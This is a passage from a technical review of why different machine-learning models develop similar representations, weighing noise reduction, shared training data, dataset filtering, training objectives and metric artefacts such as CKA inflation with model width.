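The earlier regression also used raw frequency rather than its inverse square root. A few very common words dominate such a regression. Even if the 2,521 words followed Zipf's law and their stability were an exact linear function of inverse square-root frequency, a linear regression on raw frequency would explain only about 6% of the variance. The earlier result is therefore compatible with the newer one, but it shows that frequency is a poor guide to how well two embeddings agree on any particular word.

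Lee (2019), in *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings*, trained word2vec repeatedly on the same medical abstracts. "Anaesthesia procedure" occurred 10,377 times and "knee joint operation" only 32 times, but both kept 80% of their neighbours between runs. Over all 25,491 terms, frequency correlated only weakly with stability (about 0.2).

A better predictor was how evenly a term's occurrences were spread over different context words. Lee measured this as

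$$H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log m}$$

where *m* is the number of different context words and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of each. With four context words, *H* is 1 if they are equally common and about 0.42 if one of them makes up 85% of the total. Its correlation with stability was −0.59 or −0.48, depending on how the text was prepared. So a few consistent examples may be worth as much as many inconsistent ones. Frequency captures only the number of examples, not how noisy each one is.

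### Other differences between common and rare words

Neighbour overlap also depends on how closely a word's neighbours are spaced in similarity. In Rettenmeier's English embeddings, "momentum" had an average similarity of 0.650 to "inertia" and 0.633 to "momenta". Each value varied by about 0.01 between runs, so the two neighbours sometimes swapped ranks. If the gap had been 0.1, the same variation would almost never have changed their order.

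The thesis calculated how often each word would keep its nearest neighbour if all similarities varied by the same amount. These predictions had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the measured values in every language and method, so the differences in overlap between words came almost entirely from the spacing of their neighbours rather than from differences in random variation. However, random variation depended little on word frequency in these embeddings, which were made from reshuffled text, so neighbour overlap may still respond to larger differences in error.

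Differences in how closely words are spaced could create a trend in the newer experiment, because each word's neighbours are drawn only from its own frequency window. The 500 most common words contain tight groups, such as pronouns and numbers. A window of rarer words may contain hardly any close relatives of "momentum", so its ten nearest neighbours would be chosen from many unrelated words with almost equal similarities. Overlap would then be lower for rare words even if the models represented them just as accurately. Restricting the test to nouns removes the pronouns but not the general problem. CKA does not rank neighbours, but it would also be higher for common words if their similarities varied more, because the signal would be larger relative to the same error. Comparing all words with one fixed set of reference words would help to rule this out.

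Common words tend to have more meanings, but this probably lowers agreement between models, so it can't explain why they agree more about common words. Without a sentence around it, a word such as "bank" is ambiguous, and its vector may be a mixture of meanings that depends on the training data, with more finance in one model and more rivers in another.

General word frequency only approximates how often a word appeared in each model's training data. Training data with a lot of computer code, for example, will contain "function" and "import" unusually often. Such mismatches would normally obscure a trend rather than create one, but they make it harder to estimate how fast the error shrinks. Researchers could count the words directly for models with public training data, such as the Pythia family.

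## Comparisons across released models

Word-frequency tests compare different words within the same models. Researchers can also keep the test inputs fixed, measure how well many pairs of released models agree, and relate that agreement to the models' size, training data and skill. The study of 78 vision models by Huh and colleagues is one example. These comparisons cover models that people use, but the models differ in many ways at once.

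### A regression over 435 pairs

Bangachev and colleagues measured the alignment of all 435 pairs of the 30 representations from their attribute tests, using captioned photographs. They then fitted a regression that predicts a pair's alignment from 15 variables. Twelve are the pair's smaller and larger values for six properties: number of parameters, depth, dimension of the representation, training images, training text tokens and release year. The other three record whether the comparison is between two texts, two images, or a text and an image.

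Many of these properties rise together, which makes ordinary regression coefficients unstable. Bangachev and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients *β* to minimise

$$\lVert y - X\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

where *y* holds the alignment scores, *X* holds the variables and *λ* sets the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. If two variables are identical and have a joint effect of 1, giving one of them the whole effect adds 1 to the sum of squares. Giving each of them 0.5 adds only 0.5. Ridge regression therefore spreads an effect over variables that move together, whichever of them causes it.

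Alignment between two models rose with the amount of training data of the less-trained model, for both text and images. It also rose with the release year of the older model. Pairs of text representations agreed much more than the average pair, and pairs of one text and one image representation agreed less. The pattern was similar across several penalties and three collections of photographs.

Under the noise explanation, agreement between two models depends most on the smaller of their two amounts of training data, because the noisier model limits the agreement. Suppose the signal has a variance of 1, the two models have independent errors with variances of 1 and 0.01, and error variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data. Agreement is the product of the models' correlations with the signal, which here is 1/√(2 × 1.01), or 0.70. Giving the better-trained model ten times as much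 data raises agreement only to 0.71, while giving the less-trained model ten times as much raises it to 0.95.

However, shared training data could produce the same result. Two models that each train on a random tenth of the web have a tenth of their pages in common, and this rises to four fifths if each trains on four fifths of the web. As both datasets grow, the models may therefore share more errors. Shared error raises agreement just as a drop in independent error does, so alignment scores alone can't distinguish the two.

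### What the data variables record

The 435 pairs contain much less information than 435 independent measurements would, because each representation appears in 29 pairs and all 30 come from only 12 model families. The two ViT-MAE models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, agree unusually poorly with other models and appear in 57 pairs. Both date from 2021 and were trained without text, so their poor agreement may show up in the regression as an effect of age or of missing text. Resampling whole families rather than pairs would show how much the coefficients depend on a few such models.

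The regression also includes the related pairs that Bangachev and colleagues left out of their word test. The highest value for the smaller of a pair's two token counts is 36 trillion. Only six pairs reach it, and all six consist of Qwen3 and F2LLM models, which are probably related. The apparent effect of more text at that level could therefore come from the models being related.

Another problem is that the regression uses logarithms of the token and image counts, and zero has no logarithm. Six models learned only from images, so the smaller token count is zero in 159 pairs. The smaller image count is zero in 264 pairs, which is more than half. Bangachev and colleagues don't explain how they handled the zeros. If they added 1 to every count, which is a common solution, about 99% of the variance in the logarithm of the smaller token count would reflect whether the pair includes an image-only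 model, and only about 1% would reflect how much text the other models had.

The coefficient for text could then be positive even if the amount of text made no difference, since training on any text at all may change what a model represents. The three variables for text and images don't solve this problem, because they describe the test input rather than the training data. For example, CLIP's image encoder counts as an image representation even though it learned from captions.

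The column for image data seems to mix units. It lists 142 million for DINOv2, 403 and 526 billion for the two versions of ViT-MAE, and 2.2 trillion for BEiT. The DINOv2 figure is a plausible number of photographs, but the larger figures probably count the small patches into which these models divide each image, once for every pass through the data. ViT-MAE was trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs. In the regression, ViT-MAE has at least 2,800 times as much image data as DINOv2, although it saw about a hundredth as many different photographs. For CLIP and similar models, the image figure is the same as the text figure.

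Release year and size are confounded with model type. The six language models all date from 2024 or 2025 and have at least a billion parameters, while the six image-only models are smaller and date from 2021 or 2023. A later release year can also reflect better training methods, more data filtering or more training text written by other AI models.

None of the regression's variables describes filtering, so it can't test whether cleaner data makes models agree more. It also covers only models with up to 4 billion parameters, whereas Bangachev and colleagues note that leading language models have more than a trillion. The results are compatible with the noise explanation but add little to the evidence from word frequency, which comes from comparing different words within the same models.

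### Scientific models and unfamiliar molecules

Models of matter allow a better check on whether agreement reflects knowledge, because researchers can compare their predictions with calculated physical quantities. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models. Some process the positions of atoms, some molecules written as strings of letters, and others proteins or ordinary language.

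Edamadaka and colleagues studied models that predict a material's energy from its atoms. They measured each model's error on 1,000 materials and used a nearest-neighbour variant of CKA to measure its alignment with the most accurate model, UMA Medium. The smaller a model's error, the closer its representations were to UMA Medium's.

Part of this trend may come from shared training data. The test materials came from the OMat24 dataset, which was also part of UMA's training data, so other models trained on OMat24 should both do well on these materials and resemble UMA. Consistent with this, models of different designs that were trained on OMat24 were more alike than models of the same design trained on different data. But Edamadaka and colleagues also saw the trend among versions of a single design that were all trained on OMat24. Shared data can't explain why the larger and more accurate of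 these versions resembled UMA more.

On these familiar materials, the weak models' representations differed from those of the strong models and had almost nothing in common with one another, as would be expected if their errors were independent. Edamadaka and colleagues measured this with information imbalance, the neighbour-based measure that Umar and colleagues also used.

The results were very different for OMol25, a dataset of large molecules unlike the materials most of the models were trained on. Almost all the models predicted energies poorly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information. The most similar models were now those with the same design, rather than the same training data.

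Models can agree in this way without capturing the molecules' chemistry. Suppose a molecule's size accounts for 10% of the variance in the similarities that an accurate model would assign, and the similarities from two other models depend only on size. Those two models would agree perfectly, but their similarities would have a correlation of only √0.1, or about 0.32, with the accurate ones, because both make the same error of ignoring everything except size. Training on more varied molecules could make them more accurate and, at least at first, less alike.

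The collapse appeared in information imbalance and in a measure of overall geometry, but the nearest-neighbour overlap score was still higher for familiar materials than for unfamiliar molecules. Researchers who used only that score could have missed the collapse.

A model can also be accurate without agreeing with other strong models. On QM9, a collection of small molecules, MACE-OFF predicted energies well but was only weakly aligned with them. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it learned a solution that works for small molecules but doesn't generalise, and note that the model the other strong models resembled did better on a broader test. The weak alignment may also be because MACE-OFF was trained on molecules, while most of the others were trained on materials.

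### Galaxies through different telescopes

Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, applied the same idea to astronomy. They ran 11 families of models on galaxy images from several telescopes and on spectra, which show how bright a galaxy is at each wavelength. To measure what the models' representations captured about a galaxy, they tested how well a linear formula could use them to predict its redshift (an indicator of distance), mass and rate of star formation. Predictions from larger models were more accurate, although only one of the image models had been trained mainly on galaxy images.

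Borrell and colleagues checked whether neighbour overlap rose from each model size to the next. Some comparisons were between neighbouring sizes in one family, and others were between one model's representations of the same galaxies in two kinds of observation. Overlap rose in 60 of 96 comparisons, or 62%, where chance would give 50%. Their test assumes the comparisons are independent, but the same models appear in several of them, so the evidence that size has an effect is weaker than the p-value of 0.02 implies.

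In one family, DINOv3, similarity rose with model size in only 9 of 27 comparisons, compared with 51 of the 69 comparisons without DINOv3. The smaller DINOv3 models are "students" trained to imitate one large teacher model. Larger students were generally more similar to the teacher but less similar to models from other families, even though they predicted the galaxies' properties as well or better. This suggests that added capacity brings a model closer to its own training target, which may differ from the one other models approach.

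Overlap also tracked how well the models recovered the galaxies' properties, even after Borrell and colleagues accounted for model family and number of parameters. CKA mostly did not track this. When they removed the directions that encode redshift, mass and star formation from the representations in 21 pairs of models, alignment fell in every pair. Removing random directions did not lower it. At least part of the agreement therefore reflects real properties of galaxies.

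A follow-up, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), examined 36 models layer by layer and found alignment above chance in all 139 comparisons between observations. But it found that larger models were not better aligned after controlling for representation width, telescope and model family. Most of the alignment also remained after controlling for brightness, colour and redshift, so the representations must have much in common beyond these three properties.

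Duraphe and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict redshift from representations of one telescope's images, then applied it to representations of the other telescope's images. Within one set of images, the formula explained about half of the variance in redshift (an average *R*² of 0.50). Across telescopes, *R*² was negative for every aligned pair. The median was −1.43, which means that for the median pair the squared error was 2.43 times that of always predicting the average redshift.

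This failure is less serious than the collapse in chemistry, because the representations did contain information about redshift, but not in the same form for both telescopes. Rotating all of a model's vectors, for example, leaves every galaxy's neighbours unchanged but changes the direction that encodes redshift.

Many of the astronomy comparisons also provide little evidence about noise in training data. When one model processes images from two telescopes, the same trained network produces both representations, so they can't differ because of separate training errors. Borrell and colleagues' comparisons between different model families are more relevant. In those comparisons, models that recovered more of the galaxies' properties tended to have higher average overlap with the others (correlations of 0.43 and 0.46).

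### Training objective and training domain

Two models may also agree because they were trained with the same objective. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. They measured CKA for each pair of models on each dataset, then checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The average correlation between datasets was 0.756.

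The training objective affected the consistency of model similarity across the 23 datasets more than model size or architecture did. Consistency was highest for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest for models that learn to classify labelled images. Models trained on images with captions were the most similar to one another. Similarity and consistency are different measures, because a pair of models can be consistently dissimilar on all 23 datasets.

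The effect of the training objective was also hard to separate from the effect of the data. Only models that learned from captions used the largest datasets, and none of those models trained on ImageNet. Their high similarity could come from learning with captions, from the amount of data, or from captions shared by several web datasets.

Highly accurate models were not always similar. Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of highly accurate but very different models on ImageNet, which covers many kinds of objects, but none on datasets of images from a single domain, such as flowers. A broad dataset may give models more ways to reach the right answer, such as using the background of a picture.

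The largest comparison found almost no relationship between a model's agreement with other models and its size or skill. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, gave 162 vision models 22,248 pictures of objects. They broke down each model's similarities between pictures into 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for animals or for food, and calculated how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. A model's universality score is the average over its dimensions. The table shows how this score varied with the models' properties. *ω*² estimates the share of variance between groups, and *g* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

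| Property | Models | Relationship with universality |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 162 | correlation 0.08 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 | correlation −0.04 |
| Architecture, same objective and images | 64 | *ω*² = 0.07, not significant |
| Training task, same architecture and images | 23 | *ω*² = 0.60, significant |
| Larger instead of smaller version of ImageNet | 12 | *g* = −0.18, not significant |

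The near-zero correlation with accuracy counts against the noise explanation. If each model were a shared signal plus independent errors, a model closer to the signal would agree better with all the others, including weak ones, and so have a higher average score. But accuracy on ImageNet may be a poor measure of closeness to a shared signal. The result also may not hold for newer designs, since 99 of the 162 models are convolutional networks.

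The comparison of the two ImageNet versions is too small to rule out an effect of data. With six models in each group, the uncertainty is roughly 1.1 standard deviations in either direction, so the comparison could miss even a large effect.

The effect of the training task is clearer, since these models shared a design and a set of images. Models trained to recognise objects or scenes had the highest universality in this group, and the one trained to remove noise from pictures had the lowest. The kind of training image also mattered. In a separate analysis of four models, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, and those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. The multitask hypothesis, unlike the noise explanation alone, predicts that a model trained on a large, clean dataset of faces can still have little in common with other models.

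Studies that compare models with people or brains also suggest that training objective and data matter. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well models matched human judgements of similarity, while the training dataset and objective had much larger effects. But similarity to brains is weak evidence that models resemble each other, because *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) found that many models predicted brain activity about equally well despite clear differences in their representations.

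In other comparisons, architecture mattered more. In *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026), transformers and convolutional networks formed separate groups, and architecture was the strongest predictor of similarity. One possible reason for such conflicts is that the ranking of causes depends on the test inputs. Among the scientific models, training data had the most influence on similarity for familiar inputs, and architecture had the most for unfamiliar ones.

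*From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) found that text-embedding models most resembled others of their own size. Independent errors alone can't explain this, just as they can't explain Kornblith and colleagues' results for narrow networks. Small models may share approximation errors, but models of the same size may also have other things in common.

### Separating causes in models that already exist

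Statistical controls can't fully separate causes that developers change together. A company that builds a larger model usually also collects more data, filters it differently and adopts methods that its competitors have published. If all companies did this in the same year, a regression would have no cases where only one of these changed.

Overlap between datasets is one of the most important missing variables. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) examines it together with overlap between tasks, such as recognising the same classes of object. According to the review of earlier work in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), both kinds of overlap are associated with much higher similarity, especially in combination. Developers of released models rarely publish enough about their data for outsiders to calculate how much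 their datasets overlap.

Changing a model after its release gives stronger evidence about cause. Mahner and colleagues examined nine models before and after further training on human judgements of similarity, and universality rose in eight of them. These eight came to agree more with other models because they learned from a particular kind of target. The gain doesn't require reducing noise in the original training data.

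The same study also compared seven CLIP models that had the same architecture and objective but learned from different collections of web images and captions. Their universality scores varied significantly less than those of seven models drawn at random from the full set. This suggests the choice among large web collections has little effect on how much a model has in common with vision models in general. But these collections may contain many of the same pages. Each score also averages over all the other models, so it doesn't show whether two of the seven become more alike when both learn from cleaner data.

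## Dataset filtering: less noise or the same selection

Bangachev and colleagues argue that strong models have less estimation error partly because their developers filter training data more carefully. But if several developers filter the same web pages in similar ways, their models may agree more just because they learned from the same selection of text, with the same gaps.

### How developers filter text

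Most large text datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages collected over 18 years, according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025). Much of it is spam, menus and copied text, so developers discard most of it before training.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for the web text used to train Beam, a large language model. *Olmo 3* (2025) does the same for Dolma 3, the public dataset used to train the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 language models.

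| Step | What it removes | Beam | Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | identical copies of a page | 60% of pages | 67% of pages |
| Near-duplicates | copies with small changes | 53% of tokens | 23% of pages |
| Rules | spam, garbled text, unwanted languages, heavy repetition | 63% of tokens | 85% of pages |
| Quality classifier | text that scores low on a learned measure of quality | 50% of tokens | about two thirds of pages, in combination with selection by topic |

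Each percentage is a share of what was left after the previous step, except that Dolma 3's developers applied the rules before removing duplicates. Beam's token figures exclude non-English text. Dolma 3's training mix drew on about one in 80 of the original pages.

Removing duplicates can reduce error even though it shrinks the dataset. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 sentences about quokkas, but 900 of them are copies of one sentence. If a model averaged what it read, the variance of its error would be 81% of what it would be after reading a single sentence. Keeping only one copy of each sentence would reduce this to 1%. When the same copied sentence is in every developer's crawl, their models share the error it causes, so removing the copies can make the models more accurate without making them more alike.

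Filtering rules mostly remove text with little or no information. One widely used rule requires a page to contain at least two very common English words, such as "the" or "with", which excludes lists of product codes.

Quality classifiers are small models that score each page. Dolma 3's classifier learned to distinguish ordinary web pages from four collections of good examples. One contains explanations from an internet forum. The other three are mostly text written by AI models or conversations with them. For Beam, a strong language model labelled several hundred thousand pages as good or bad, and a smaller classifier learned from these labels.

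Most of these steps don't check facts, so a well-written page with a false claim can pass all of them. Some developers do try to score accuracy. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes filters that rate factual accuracy along with grammar and depth, but these filters are fine-tuned versions of Qwen, another company's language model, and may repeat its factual errors.

Better filters make training more efficient. Reflection AI compared its classifier with the widely used one from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a public project for testing text filters. Models trained on text filtered by the DCLM classifier would have needed on average 1.35 times as much computing power to predict general web text as well as models trained with Reflection AI's classifier.

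### How developers filter captioned images

Models such as CLIP learn from captioned images, and the main noise in this data is captions that don't match their images, such as "click to enlarge" under a photograph of a dog. Developers usually remove mismatched pairs with an existing CLIP model, which turns each image and caption into vectors and scores the pair by how closely the vectors point in the same direction. The standard baseline in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores.

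DFN-2B, a well-known dataset of this kind, was filtered more strictly. Its developers trained a CLIP model as a filter and used it to keep the top 15% of a public pool of 12.8 billion pairs. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) reports that a model trained on DFN-2B classified 81.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly without training on ImageNet's labels.

In a smaller experiment in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025), filters that kept a quarter of the pairs raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points compared with unfiltered data, but hardly changed average performance over 38 tasks. If the filters had only removed noise, most tasks would probably have improved. The filters may also have shifted the data towards the kinds of objects in ImageNet, although losing three quarters of the data could have cancelled out gains on other tasks.

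### When cleaner data reduces independent error

Filtering can reduce noise, but it also discards data. In Umar and Laio's linear theory, when examples are plentiful, the variance of a model's independent error is roughly the noise variance divided by the number of examples. A filter that keeps a tenth of the data therefore reduces this error only if it cuts the noise variance to less than a tenth of its original value. If a developer has more text than it can train on, filtering doesn't reduce the number of training examples, so any reduction in noise helps.

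Developers of large models are no longer clearly in that position. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion of them were unique, so it processed each text 1.7 times on average. Discarding more text would have meant repeating the rest more often.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this trade-off on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They made five filtered versions of the sample. The loosest filter kept half of the tokens, and the strictest, the full DCLM procedure, kept 2.1%, or about 14 million. They trained models of different sizes on each version for different lengths of time and measured how well the models predicted other text.

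The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than without any. But models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered data would beat training on data filtered by a standard set of rules only at about 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs, so filtering still helps.

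They also deliberately added junk to the sample, some of it random letters and some of it real web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds hurt the smallest model, but the harm shrank as models grew. A model with 330 million parameters even did better with the shuffled pages than without them, unless there was eight times as much shuffled text as real text. Shuffled pages still contain information about which words occur together, and a large enough model can apparently learn that they are a separate kind of text.

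If large models can separate junk from useful text, removing the junk should raise alignment mainly between small models. That is a problem for the idea that cleaner data explains why the strongest models agree most. However, Mohri and colleagues measured prediction error, which can stay the same even if representations change.

A model can recognise junk by its form, but not false statements. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions from a standard knowledge test and had a language model judge them. On astronomy questions, an average of 2.0 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. By this rough measure, most of the noise in web text is irrelevant rather than false. Irrelevant text uses up training compute but gives models few specific mistakes to share.

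### The same pages, filters and writers

Models from different companies rarely have independent training data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that today's large models can't be fully independent, because Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on sources such as Common Crawl, GitHub and Wikipedia.

Filtering can greatly increase the overlap between developers' training data. If two developers each keep a random tenth of the same crawl, they share a tenth of their pages. If they both select their tenth with the same classifier, all their pages are the same. If they use different classifiers whose scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, they share about 32%.

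Some filters are based on the same earlier work. Dolma 3's rules closely follow DCLM's, and two of the four collections used as examples of good text to train its classifier are the ones DCLM used. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) adapted DCLM's classifier to filter openly licensed text, but set the threshold so low that it removed only the noisiest pages.

Image datasets have even more in common. According to *MobileCLIP2* (2025), DFN-2B and another large dataset, DataComp-1B, are both subsets of the same pool. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) notes that the LAION datasets were also selected mainly by match scores from a CLIP model. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes a dataset of about 10 billion pairs that came from a different source, Facebook and Instagram, but were filtered with MetaCLIP, a model of the same type. If CLIP models tend to give low scores to correct captions of some objects,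 all these datasets may contain too few of those objects.

However, quality filters can score the same pages very differently. Reflection AI had a strong language model rank about 100 pages by quality. The ranking's correlation was 0.02 with the scores from DCLM's classifier and 0.37 with those from FineWeb-Edu, another popular classifier, designed to find educational text. The correlation was 0.88 for Reflection's own classifier, but that classifier had learned from a similar language-model judge. A company that uses DCLM's classifier may therefore select quite different pages from one that builds its own.

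Text written by AI models is another source of overlap. After its main training, Olmo 3 trained on a further 100 billion tokens of selected text, about 58% of which came from sources labelled synthetic, according to the *Olmo 3* paper. Qwen models rewrote mathematical web pages and wrote questions about Wikipedia articles, and GPT-4o mini turned forum discussions into quiz questions. The mix also included worked solutions from Gemini and Llama-based models.

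If GPT-4o mini consistently misunderstands a topic, a model trained on its quiz questions may learn the mistake. Other developers who generate training text with GPT-4o mini would then get the same error, even from different web pages. But synthetic text is only about 1% of Olmo 3's training tokens, so its effect on how the model represents ordinary words may be small. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the lack of variety in language models' outputs to pretraining, but they suspect the cause is the training objective rather than shared text.

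### Varying the overlap between two datasets

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shared data directly in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (also titled *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*). They trained pairs of small models with the same design and varied the share *α* of training examples the two had in common, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Every model had the same number of examples, and the overlap was the same within each class of picture.

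The models included image classifiers, small language models trained on children's stories or Shakespeare, and autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct pictures. Li and colleagues trained ten pairs for each image dataset and six for each text dataset, using different random seeds. CKA generally rose with *α*, both on test data similar to the training data and on unfamiliar data. Some autoencoder results were exceptions, which they attribute to that network's small capacity.

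Since the amount and quality of each model's data stayed the same, less noise can't explain the rise, but overlap between the models' data can. If each model's error comes from averaging over a limited sample, two models that share a fraction *α* of their examples also share a fraction *α* of their error variance. With a signal variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, agreement rises from 0.80 with no shared examples to 0.90 with half shared and 1 with all shared, while each model's correlation with the signal stays at 0.89.

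Real networks don't reach perfect agreement, partly because they start from different random weights. But the effect is in the same direction, so overlap alone can produce a trend in alignment. The image classifiers' accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.34 percentage points, so there is no sign that more similar models were much more accurate.

Li and colleagues also varied how much the models' tasks had in common. In one version, they had the two models share more and more classes or text collections, so the models also shared more data. CKA mostly rose, but on two image datasets with many classes, it fell when they tested the classifiers on familiar kinds of pictures.

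Another version trained both models on the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but varied how much their labelling tasks overlapped. At the lowest level of overlap, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two properties, one of which they shared. At the highest level, both learned shape, digit and colour. CKA rose with the overlap between tasks.

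However, the tasks also became more detailed, going from 8 or 10 classes at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. According to Huh and colleagues' multitask hypothesis, this alone could have raised CKA, even if the models had learned different sets of 800 classes.

To compare the causes, Li and colleagues calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was 0.36 for data overlap, 0.57 for task overlap and 0.75 for both together. These numbers are weak evidence that shared tasks matter more than shared data, because they come from different datasets and models and measure how predictable CKA is rather than how much it changes.

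The type of training text matters as well as the specific examples. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compared models trained on children's stories with models trained on computer code, using English sentences as test inputs. From the fifth block of layers on, CKA between two story-trained models was 0.39 higher than between a story-trained and a code-trained model. Stories and code differ much more than two filtered versions of the web do, so the choice of quality classifier probably has a far smaller effect.

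### What filters do to rare material

Filters can also raise estimation error by discarding useful text. Reflection AI applied a standard set of rules to the mathematical, scientific and programming pages it had selected with its own methods. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each field, presumably because rules designed for ordinary prose misclassify formulas and code as garbled text. In a simple average, losing that much data makes the random error 2.2 to 2.9 times as large.

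*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained on 100 billion almost unfiltered image-text pairs with one trained for ten passes over a random tenth of them. The larger dataset brought no significant improvement on common Western-centred tests, but it raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% on a test of identifying where pictures of household items come from. Models apparently need a very large dataset to learn much about rare material.

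When Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to select 5 billion pairs with English text, the selected data was less culturally diverse, and the problem persisted at 100 billion examples. A filter can therefore reduce error for common objects and raise it for rare ones. Neighbour overlap averaged over mostly common inputs would then rise, hiding the greater error on rare ones.

Filtering could lower or raise agreement about rare objects. If only a few pictures of an unfamiliar festival remain, each model might represent it differently. If the filter removes nearly all of them, the models might agree because they all represent the festival as a generic crowd.

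### An experiment to separate the two explanations

No published study appears to have tested whether models trained on filtered data align more closely with each other than models trained on the same amount of unfiltered data. Such a test would be useful, but it couldn't show whether any increase in alignment came from less noise or from a shared selection of data, because a single filter changes both.

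In a better experiment, researchers would split a large crawl into two halves that share no pages or near-duplicates. They would train models in pairs, one on each half, all with the same design and number of tokens. In half of the pairs, the same quality classifier would select pages for both models. In the rest, each model would have its own classifier, built from different examples of good text. Within each group, some datasets would contain only selected pages, while in others discarded pages would replace half of the text.

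The table gives invented numbers to show what the results might look like if both explanations were partly right. The signal has a variance of 1 and the error from each classifier's selection has a variance of 0.25. All other error is independent, with a variance of 0.25 in the filtered datasets and 0.5 in those with discarded pages.

| Classifier | Data | Agreement | Correlation with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
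| Separate | with discarded pages | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Separate | filtered | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Common | with discarded pages | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Common | filtered | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Removing the discarded pages raises the values in both columns, while using a common classifier raises only agreement. Researchers therefore need an outside standard as well as an alignment score. For example, they could check whether cities close together on a map have similar representations. Human judgements of similarity would work for a wider range of words, as long as none of the classifiers was trained on them.

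The experiment should include models of several sizes because the results of Mohri and colleagues suggest that the pages filters discard do less harm to larger models. It should also test rare and common words separately. A group of models trained on completely unfiltered text would show the total effect of filtering as developers practise it.

Measuring alignment among existing models would be a first step that requires no new training. Mohri and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Comparing these models couldn't separate the two explanations, but it could show whether filtering raises alignment at all.

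## Corrections for model width, depth and choice of metric

The explanations so far are based on the assumption that a higher alignment score means more similar representations. But strong models usually have more dimensions and layers than weak ones, and both differences can raise a score even if two representations have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues measured this inflation and developed a way to remove it.

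### Why CKA rises with width

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for how high CKA is by chance. If one keeps two models' representations but pairs their *n* inputs at random, the average CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}$$

where *D* is a model's effective number of dimensions. It equals the actual number if the representations vary equally in all dimensions, and is close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one.

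The toy models of five words had one number per word, so their chance level is 1/4, a third of their CKA of 0.76. If each model had two dimensions with equal variance, the chance level would be 1/2, and with four it would be 1. It would reach 1 because five points can vary equally in four dimensions only if they are all the same distance apart, and any two such arrangements match perfectly however the words are paired. The chance level of neighbour overlap, *k*/(*n* − 1), doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

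The same thing happens at realistic sizes. Suppose two representations consist of unrelated random numbers, with *d* units in each model. Every unit in one model correlates slightly, by chance, with every unit in the other. Gröger and colleagues prove that the numerator of CKA, written with covariances instead of raw sums, therefore averages *d*²/(*n* − 1) rather than zero. The denominator is roughly *d* + *d*²/*n*, so CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). If the models are related, with a true CKA of *c*, the measured value is about (*c* + *d*/*n*)/(1 + *d*/*n*). The table uses these approximations with *n* = 1,024 inputs.

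| Dimensions | CKA, unrelated models | CKA, true value 0.25 | Neighbour overlap, unrelated models (*k* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

In the third column, CKA more than doubles even though the wide models are no more alike than the narrow ones. More test inputs would reduce this inflation, but the best-known experiment used only 1,024, and some of its models had several times that many dimensions.

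The effect also appears in real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models from two families whose members differ in width but not in training data or objective. On the same 1,024 images, the chance level rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88).

### Why the best pair of layers scores too high

Huh and colleagues kept only the highest score over all pairs of layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 40-layer model gives 960 pairs, and so 960 chances for a high score by luck.

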